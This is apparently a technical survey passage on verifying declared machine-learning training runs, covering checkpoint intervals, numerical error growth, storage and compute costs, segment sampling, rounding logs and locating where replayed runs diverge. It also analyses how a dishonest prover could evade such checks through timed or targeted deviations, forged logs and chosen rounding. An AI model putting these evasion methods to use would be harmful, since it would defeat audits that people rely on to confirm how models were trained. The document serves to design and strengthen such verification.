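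A verifier therefore has to know how the error grows before loosening the tolerance to reduce storage. Suppose it assumes that the error is random noise that training doesn't amplify, so it makes the tolerance ten times looser and lets the prover save a hundredth as many checkpoints. If the error actually grows by 1% per step, the looser tolerance only allows segments to be 24% longer. Honest provers will then fail verification, and dishonest ones can make deviations ten times larger than before.

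Measuring the error at several lengths shows which law applies, if the lengths are large enough. Each time the length doubles, the error rises by a factor of 1.4 for random noise and 2 for a constant bias. With amplification of 1% per step, it rises by a factor of 1.9 from 50 to 100 steps, which looks much like a bias. The factor is 2.9 from 100 to 200 steps and 7.4 from 200 to 400. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the error of replayed fine-tuning rose with the number of steps replayed, but either amplification or a build-up of new noise could cause that rise.

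A verifier can also miss small deviations in long segments if the tolerance is a fraction of the distance the weights move over the segment. If steps point in unrelated directions, leaving out one of $k$ steps causes an error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of that distance. A verifier with a 5% tolerance can therefore detect a single missing step only in segments of fewer than 400 steps, or fewer than 100 with a 10% tolerance. These limits apply even if honest replays match perfectly.

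### What each saved state costs

A checkpoint that allows an exact restart must hold the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight. If each weight and each average takes 4 bytes, a checkpoint for a language model with 7 billion weights needs 12 bytes per weight, or 84 GB.

| Checkpoint interval | Saved states | Storage | Typical honest error at 1% growth |
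|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 500 | 42 TB | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 steps | 5,000 | 420 TB | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Using ten times as much storage makes the error more than 8,000 times smaller. If the noise were random and not amplified, the error would be only about three times smaller.

The storage formula from Jia and colleagues counts only the weights, so for AdamW it gives a third of the true figure. They suggest saving in 16 bits, which would halve the storage, but FP16 is 8,192 times coarser than 32-bit arithmetic. Each replay would therefore start with an error unless the prover also continued training from the rounded weights. If that initial error is 8,192 times the noise assumed above, the longest segment at 1% growth and a tolerance of 10⁻³ falls from 960 steps to about 250.

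Saving also takes time, though large training runs already save regularly in case of a crash. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a language model pre-training run on 504 GPUs in which each save took 18 to 31.7 seconds. The interval between saves was 2.2 hours in one phase of the training and 81.5 minutes in a later one. The standard estimate of the share of time lost is

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

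where $\delta$ is the time per save, $T$ the interval and $M$ the average time between failures, here 56.2 hours. The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work that the trainer has to repeat after a crash. At the 81.5-minute interval, the total was 1.82%, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

If each step took five seconds, those two intervals would be about 1,600 and 980 steps long. If a verifier could accept segments of that length, the prover would have to keep its old checkpoints but wouldn't need to save any extra ones. Saving every 100 steps would add 3.6% to 6.3% to the training time if training paused for each save.

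*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the pauses by sending a copy of the gradients that training machines already exchange to a separate group of CPUs, which apply them to their own copy of the model. This produces a checkpoint at every step without slowing training. For verification, the prover would still have to store the past states. The CPUs would also have to round each update exactly as the GPUs do, or the saved states would differ slightly from the ones used in training.

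The verifier usually spends most of its time replaying steps. Xia and colleagues measured about 3.5 seconds per replayed step and 0.1 seconds to load a checkpoint when fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 1,000-step segment takes nearly an hour. Their checkpoints were small because the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights. The states in the example are 84 GB each, and checking one segment requires two of them, which would take over two minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second.

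### Committing to more states than the prover stores

In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, the prover commits to the state at every segment boundary by publishing its hash, but may store only some of the states. If the verifier picks a segment whose starting state is missing, the prover rebuilds it by rerunning training from the last stored state, and the published hash shows whether the rebuilt state matches the original.

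In the storage example, the prover could hash every 100th state but store only every 1,000th. Storage would stay at 42 TB, while the verifier would replay 100 steps at a time and could use the much smaller tolerance. The prover would have to rerun up to 1,000 steps for each segment checked.

This works only if the prover's machines can repeat a computation bit for bit, which is easier than matching the verifier's machines but slows training. When Xia and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model, repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping together added 13% to 50% to the training time. The hashing alone added less than 1%. If some layers' results can't be reproduced exactly, Jin and colleagues save those layers at every boundary and the rest less often.

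Lengthening the segments saves less storage if the prover also has to record something at every step. Jin and colleagues divide the network into groups of layers and store the values that pass between the groups, so that a verifier can check one group at a time in a protected area of the provider's processor. For a model with 14 billion weights, doubling the segment from 8 to 16 steps reduced storage only from 206 to 179 GB per 2,048 training examples.

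Storage can also be reduced by checking the run while it is in progress and deleting most states along the way. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the prover commits at the end of each epoch, keeps the segments that the verifier then draws, and deletes the rest. This reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their small networks. For a language model trained for only one epoch, the prover could do the same after each block of steps. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, a block of 10,000 steps would need about 8.4 TB in the example, plus space for the segments drawn from earlier blocks.

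If segments are checked during training, the prover learns which ones have been drawn. If the total number of draws is fixed, a prover who has seen all of them knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with the same probability, so that past draws give no information about later ones. Jin and colleagues prefer to check after training has finished, but then the prover has to keep the states until the audit.

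### OVIG's costs and its rule for the interval

*OVIG* estimates the storage and data transfer needed to audit a million steps of fine-tuning that changes 24.9 million weights of a language model. With a checkpoint at every step, the prover stores 90.60 TiB (a TiB is about 1.1 TB). With one every 2,000 steps, it stores 46.48 GiB, about 2,000 times less. For an audit that covers 5% of the segments, this wider spacing reduces the evidence sent to each verifier from 8.83 TiB to 4.53 GiB.

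These figures correspond to 4 bytes per weight, because the fine-tuning uses plain gradient descent, which has no running averages to save. Training all of the model's 4 billion weights with AdamW would make each state about 480 times larger, so even the 2,000-step interval would require about 24 TB.

*OVIG* also gives the total computing time as a multiple of training without verification. This total is for a committee of five verifiers and excludes the one-time calibration.

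| Share of segments checked | 1 step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 16.5 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 26.8 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 15% | 37.1 | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

One-step segments take a lot of computing time even when the verifiers check only 1% of them. Judging by the figures, committing to a million states takes about five times as long as the training itself. Lengthening the segments to 100 steps achieves most of the reduction in computing time, and going from 500 to 2,000 steps reduces it little further. But storage keeps halving each time the interval doubles.

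Checking fewer segments takes less work but makes cheating less likely to be caught, so the prover has to put down a larger deposit, which it loses if a check fails. At 2,000 steps per segment, the required deposit is about $2,436 if the verifiers check 1% of the segments, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. *OVIG* recommends checking 5% or 10% of segments at this length.

Its rule for choosing the interval is to test several candidates and take the largest that meets two limits:

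$$k^* = \max\{\,k : \eta(k) \le \eta_{\max},\; A(k) \le A_{\max}\,\}$$

Here $\eta(k)$ is the rate at which honest segments of length $k$ fail, and $A(k)$ is the effect of the strongest manipulation that still passes. The verifier chooses the limits on both. *OVIG*'s gradient check blocked the targeted changes tested at 2,000 steps, so the paper can recommend such a long interval. A check based on weight distance would need a much shorter interval for the same model.

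The rule needs no formula for how the error grows, since the tests measure its consequences directly. But testing long segments takes a lot of computation. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of honest segments fail, a verifier needs about 600 honest replays without a failure. At 2,000 steps each, that is 1.2 million steps, more than the million-step run itself. A growth law measured on a few dozen segments can first narrow the candidate distances. The limit on manipulation also covers only the attacks that the verifier thinks to try.

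### How many segments to draw

If a share $s$ of the segments is false, the chance that $m$ random draws all miss them is about

$$(1-s)^m$$

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one false segment, the verifier needs 29 draws if 10% of the segments are false, 299 if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false. It needs slightly fewer draws if it never picks the same segment twice. Drawing a false segment exposes it only if the segment fails its replay, which a loose tolerance doesn't guarantee.

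The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the length of the segments, but longer segments take more steps to replay. Replaying 29 segments takes 1,450 steps if each has 50 steps, and 58,000 if each has 2,000. A verifier that replays a fixed number of steps can therefore draw fewer segments when they are longer. The table gives the chance of drawing at least one false segment when a verifier replays 5,000 of 500,000 steps.

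| False part of the run | 50 segments of 100 steps | 5 segments of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The last 50,000 steps | 99.5% | 41% |
| Ten separate steps, far apart | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| One step | 1% | 1% |

For the same amount of replay, checking short segments is at least as good for catching fraud as checking long ones. If the false steps are far apart, the extra steps in each long segment exactly make up for checking fewer segments. But if the prover invented a long stretch of training, checking more segments gives a better chance of catching it, because one false step is enough to fail a segment and any further false steps in it add nothing. Short segments also accumulate less honest numerical error, which could otherwise let a single false step go unnoticed.

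Jin and colleagues calculate a similar effect for a prover who replaces 10% of the training data with malicious examples. If the verifier checks 20% of the blocks, its chance of catching this is 36% with eight-step blocks and 59% with four-step blocks. The same bad data falls into more blocks when the blocks are shorter.

A verifier can also pick individual steps at random and replay training from the checkpoint before each one. For a 200-step run with a checkpoint every five steps and five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random picks have a 23% chance of including a skipped update. The chance of replaying at least one is 55%, because picking a later step in the same segment replays the skipped update too.

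Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual their reported loss change and update size are, then take most draws from the top 15% instead of drawing uniformly. When the prover secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five of 200 steps, the ranked method needed 19 draws for a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, while uniform drawing needed 74. When the prover skipped updates, the ranked method needed 92 draws in two runs and 33 in a third.

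They also timed complete audits of a smaller model, with enough draws for a 90% chance of picking a false step. The ranking shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two patterns of learning rate changes but lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates. They calculated the number of draws from the positions of the false steps, which a real verifier wouldn't know. The prover also supplies the reported values and can make false steps look ordinary, so some draws should remain uniformly random.

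### Denser checkpoints early in training

The first segments should be shorter if honest error grows faster at the start of training, as several results suggest. The image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues lost much of their sensitivity within the first 0.5% of training. In the billion-weight language model of Chang and colleagues, the early gap suggested growth of 5% to 9% per step. At those rates, with the noise and tolerance assumed at the start of this section, the longest segment would be only about 120 to 210 steps. In *OVIG*, differences were larger early in training, both for single steps and for segments of 200 and 400 steps.

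These results don't show how long the later segments can be. The gap in the billion-weight model grew slowly after step 100, but by then it was approaching its limit. In a replay from step 1,000, the gap would start at zero and might grow much faster. In the small language model of Liu and colleagues, sensitivity sometimes peaked well after the start of training, so a schedule that lengthens the segments over time could fail there.

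Saving checkpoints often at the start of a run adds little storage, because that period is short. In the 500,000-step example, saving every 50 steps for the first 5,000 steps and every 1,000 steps after that produces 595 checkpoints. They take up 50 TB, compared with 42 TB for saving every 1,000 steps throughout the run and 840 TB for saving every 50 steps.

The verifier can sample unevenly spaced segments the same way as evenly spaced ones. If it is equally likely to draw any segment, every step has the same chance of being checked, however long its segment is. In this schedule, 17% of the draws would fall in the first 1% of the steps, but those segments are so short that they would make up only about 1% of the replayed steps. However, the verifier needs a separate tolerance for each segment length.

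A pilot measurement could set the whole schedule:

1. Save the full state at about ten points, including the start, the end of the warm-up, any sudden change in the learning rate and a point near the end.
2. From each saved state, run the same steps several times on the types of hardware that the prover and verifier will use.
3. Record the distance between the runs after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, and plot it on a logarithmic scale.
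4. Find the length at which the largest distance, multiplied by a safety factor, reaches the tolerance. Use that length, or a shorter one, until the next point.

The test runs should be at least as long as the longest segment the verifier is considering, since growth in a few directions can fail to show up at first. With three runs of 1,000 steps at each of ten points, the pilot takes 30,000 steps, or 6% of the run in the example. It could still miss a brief rise in sensitivity between two points, so the verifier should add points wherever neighbouring results differ widely. Until the pilot is finished, the prover should save checkpoints more often than seems necessary, because it can delete extra ones later but can't recover missing ones without bit-exact replay.

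## Whether amplification helps or hinders the verifier

Amplification forces a verifier to keep segments short or accept larger errors, but it may also make cheating harder. A false training log has to produce the right weights, and in a sensitive process even a small mistake in the log should produce different ones. Jia and colleagues conclude from their entropy theorem that training therefore favours the defender over the forger. The argument has some force when a thief wants to claim someone else's model, but it is much weaker for checking declared training, because amplification also enlarges the errors in honest runs.

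### Why a false log is hard to forge

The thief in this argument has copied a finished model. He knows its final weights but not the starting weights, the batches or the states in between. He needs to produce a training log that ends at the final weights, and doing so must take less work than training the model.

An attacker could try to repeat the training. Without the original seeds and batches, he would end up with different weights, and Jia and colleagues argue that rounding noise would cause the same problem even if he had them. That is not always true, because on a machine that repeats its own results exactly, the original seeds and batches would produce the same weights. In that case, the owner is protected by keeping the seeds and batches secret.

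He could also run training backwards from the final weights. At each step he has to find the earlier weights $w_{t-1}$ that solve

$$w_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L(w_{t-1}) = w_t$$

Jia and colleagues took their two ResNets back 50 steps this way, then replayed the steps forwards. The one-step error was 4.8% of the reference distance for the ResNet-20 and 1.6% for the ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% in logs of honest training. When they went back to the start of a 50-step run, the weights they reached also failed the test for random starting weights.

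Sensitivity doesn't make this hard, though, because the thief's errors fade in the directions where training amplifies gaps. They grow in the directions where training shrinks them. A forward step multiplies a small gap by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature, and a backward step divides it by the same number. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −2, a gap grows by 20% forwards and shrinks by 17% backwards. With a curvature of 5, it halves forwards and doubles backwards. With a curvature of 10, the forward step removes the gap entirely, so the new weights contain no information about where the run was along that direction.

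Each backward step also needs at least one gradient calculation. Jia and colleagues conjecture that going backwards always takes at least as much work as training, but have no proof. Nguyen and colleagues cite later research in which forged logs passed this kind of check with less work than honest training requires.

A third option is to join two genuine logs. The thief trains a new network briefly from random weights, jumps to the stolen weights, and fine-tunes them a little. The jump is about as long as the reference distance, so a verifier who replays the largest movement in each epoch finds it. This check works because unrelated networks are far apart, and it would work just as well if training did not amplify small differences during the replay.

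A prover who declares its own training has an easier task than the thief, because it doesn't have to reach weights that someone else has fixed. It can deviate from the training it declares, save its real states, and submit whatever weights come out. Each replay starts from one of those states and has to match only the next one, to within the tolerance, so the difference between the declared and real training is amplified for only $k$ steps instead of a whole run.

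### Tampering and noise grow together

Suppose a deliberate change and a rounding error enter at the same step and in the same direction, and the change is 100 times larger. As long as both stay small, every later step multiplies them by the same factor, so the change is still 100 times larger at the end of the segment, whether both have grown 10,000-fold or almost disappeared.

In a real replay, new noise enters at every step, so the timing of the change matters. If a change of size $D$ has $m$ steps of the segment left after it, and each step adds independent noise of size $\sigma$, the ratio of the change to the typical honest error at the end is

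$$R = \frac{D\, g^{m}}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{g^2 - 1}{g^{2k} - 1}}$$

Without amplification, this becomes $D/(\sigma\sqrt{k})$. The table gives the ratio for a change 100 times as large as one step's noise.

| Growth factor $g$ | Change in step 1 of 100 | Change in step 1 of 1,000 | Change in step 100 of 100 | Change in step 1,000 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.6 | 0.0006 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
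| 1.01 | 15 | 14 | 5.6 | 0.0007 |

In a one-step segment, the ratio would be 100 in every row, so a longer segment never makes a single change easier to detect. But the argument from sensitivity is partly right, because with growth of 1% per step, a change in the first step stays about 14 times larger than the honest error however long the segment is, while without growth it gradually becomes too small to distinguish from that error.

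However, the prover chooses when to deviate. With the same 1% growth, a change in the last of 1,000 steps is hidden among rounding errors from early steps, which have had the whole segment to grow. Where gaps shrink, the prover would deviate early, since only 0.004% of a change in the first step remains after 1,000 steps. The saved weights are then almost exactly those honest training would have produced, so this kind of cheating matters mainly if the declaration is about something other than the weights, such as which data the prover used. If the prover picks the best moment to deviate, a long segment is safest for the verifier when training neither enlarges nor shrinks gaps.

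A small change that the prover repeats at every step acts like a constant bias, so it is easier to catch in a long segment. Amplification makes this bias harder to detect. If each change is only as large as one step's typical noise, the changes add up to 32 times the honest error after 1,000 steps without amplification, but only 14 times with 1% growth per step.

Once two runs are as far apart as they can get, the size of the original change hardly affects the distance between them. In the fine-tuning experiments of Kwok and colleagues, making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by only 3% to 4%. A verifier who compared weights at that point could not tell a rounding error from a much larger deliberate change.

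### Changes aimed at a weak spot

The ratio in the table assumes that tampering and noise lie in the same direction. But a prover can choose the direction of a deliberate change, while the arithmetic usually determines the direction of rounding errors.

This makes a single tolerance for weight distance risky. With noise of 10⁻⁸ per step, the typical honest error after 1,000 steps is 1.5 × 10⁻³ in a direction that grows by 1% per step but only 3 × 10⁻⁷ in a flat one. A verifier who measures total distance has to allow for the larger error. A prover can then make a change in any flat direction nearly 5,000 times larger than the typical honest error there.

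The targeted attacks in *OVIG* fit this explanation, since they passed the weight-distance check more often as segments got longer. If amplification had exposed tampering faster than it enlarged honest error, longer segments should have made the attacks less successful. In one-step segments of Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack that passed the check raised the score of the attacker's chosen wrong answer by an average of 0.00013, compared with 0.62 without any check.

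A verifier could measure the gap in each direction separately, but this also becomes less useful over long segments. As gaps grow, they gradually turn towards the fastest-growing directions, so honest errors and early tampering start to look alike. The gradient check in *OVIG* stopped these attacks, but it gives little weight to changes in flat directions.

*OVIG* also compares gradients because many trainers clip them, scaling down any gradient above a set length. A deliberate change to a long gradient then has less effect on the weights. But clipping scales down the rounding errors in that gradient by the same factor, so the verifier finds the change harder to distinguish only from noise that enters later, such as the rounding of the stored weights.

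### Removing the first difference

If the prover and verifier round every result identically, an honest replay has no numerical error for training to amplify. The check then fails if even one bit of the saved state differs, whatever the growth factor, so only storage and computing time limit the length of a segment. A change can go undetected only if it fades until every bit matches again, in which case the saved state is the same as in an honest run.

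Srivastava and colleagues achieved this between different GPUs with their log of rounding decisions, which covers every layer, both when running the network and when computing gradients. The verifier needs the log when the two GPUs' 64-bit results fall on either side of a rounding tie. Suppose only whole numbers can be stored. If the prover gets 1.49999 and the verifier gets 1.50001, these round to 1 and 2. The log shows that the prover rounded down, so the verifier uses 1 as well.

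The verifier mustn't copy all of the prover's rounding decisions. Suppose values are rounded to whole numbers, and the prover gets 1.00001 where the verifier gets 0.99999. Ordinary rounding gives both of them 1, but the prover has rounded down, and a verifier who also rounded down would get 0. The prover therefore records a direction only if its value is far enough from the nearest storable number, and otherwise writes "ignore". The right threshold depends on the operation. Convolutions, which involve long sums, differed more between GPUs than normalisation layers did, so more of their rounding decisions had to be logged.

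The exact matches between the three GPU types (NVIDIA's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) required extra storage and time. The table lists both for the 78,000-step ResNet-50 run and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model, on Shakespeare.

| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log with one byte per decision | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five decisions per byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
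| The same log after compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The compressed log would take about 7.5 TB for the ResNet's 78,000 steps. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that for GPT-2 the log is over 140 times smaller than checkpoints saved at every step, which would take 2.78 GB each. But a prover can instead save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which averages 2.8 MB per step, whereas the log has to cover every step that a verifier might replay.

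Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For the ResNet, the verifier needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million decisions logged per step. Coarser rounding reduced that number further, and the verifier needed no corrections in tests where the prover kept 27 or fewer of the 32 bits. Keeping 26 bits did not lower accuracy. Omitting the log entirely would still be risky, because one missed tie in tens of thousands of steps is enough to make the two runs diverge.

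Recorded rounding also lets the prover influence the final model. A prover who knows which GPU the verifier will use can work out when the verifier will follow the log, and choose the rounding direction in those cases. With $n$ such choices, the prover could select from $2^n$ models, all of which would pass. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small because there are few such cases and all of these models use the declared data and settings. They also found that changing the GPU moved the final weights by 1.1 on average, compared with 133 for changing the data order, so a client who would accept any data order has little reason to worry.

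Neither reason is fully convincing. At 25 cases per step, the ResNet run has about two million choices, and when Jia and colleagues replayed whole runs, numerical noise moved the weights almost as far apart as those of unrelated runs. A better reason is that the prover can't predict what a choice will lead to without doing the training. Amplification helps the verifier here, although without it the choices would hardly matter.

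Later systems avoid the rounding log. *Verde*, for example, comes with a library that fixes the order of every addition. Different threads can compute different entries of a matrix product, but each entry's sum always runs in the same order. With the library, training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The library works only in 32 bits and on one GPU at a time. *Verde* also objects that the rounding log requires the differences between GPUs to stay within the extra bits of a 64-bit calculation, which nothing guarantees.

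A verifier can instead accept some noise to save on storage. According to *OVIG*, the rounding log for a million steps of fine-tuning requires about 1,150 times as much storage and data transfer as the paper's own tolerance-based check, and adds 4.75 times as much computation. The log is so large partly because it has to cover the whole model even if only a few weights are being trained.

### Finding where two runs part

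When an exact replay fails, the verifier can infer little about the cause from the size of the final mismatch, because training may have amplified a single wrong bit into a mismatch as large as one caused by serious fraud. The verifier can learn more from the first step at which the runs differ, because training has not yet amplified the difference.

Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree to find where two training runs first differ. Each saved state has a hash, each pair of hashes has a joint hash, and so on up to a single hash for the whole run. If the top hashes differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down and follow the earliest branch that doesn't match. With a hash every five steps, a 78,000-step run has about 15,600 saved states, and the search takes 14 rounds. It ends at the first saved state on which the parties disagree, and a judge can then replay just the steps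 between the previous state and that one. However, the verifier must first repeat the whole training run to have hashes to compare.

*Verde* continues the search inside the step. Both parties hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and a referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

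The same approach can work without exact agreement. Once the parties in *TAO* have narrowed a dispute to one operation, the final check uses inputs that both accept, so earlier errors can't affect it. In *TAO*'s tests, attacks that stayed within tolerances measured on real GPUs never changed a model's answer, and small permitted deviations did not naturally build up from one operation to the next. But those tests covered only single runs of trained models. Training feeds each result into thousands of further steps, which may amplify a deviation.

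Locating the difference narrows down the cause but doesn't always settle it. In *Verde*, the referee can tell whether the parties ran different operations, used different inputs, or got different outputs from the same inputs. Different operations or inputs mean that someone departed from the declared program. A different output could come from a defective chip, another software version or a deliberate change. Repeating the operation on the same machine and on others would help identify the cause, because a software difference should recur while an occasional fault may not.

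A prover and verifier can have different inputs even when both are honest. Srivastava and colleagues found that several GPU models produced the same random numbers from the same seed only up to a certain quantity per request. One older GPU's numbers began to differ when a program requested 40,961 at once, and the RTX 2080 Ti's began to differ at 69,633. The dropout in their GPT-2 training needed more than that, so an honest prover and verifier on different GPUs would have switched off different units and failed an exact comparison. They fixed this by drawing the numbers in batches of at most 40,960.
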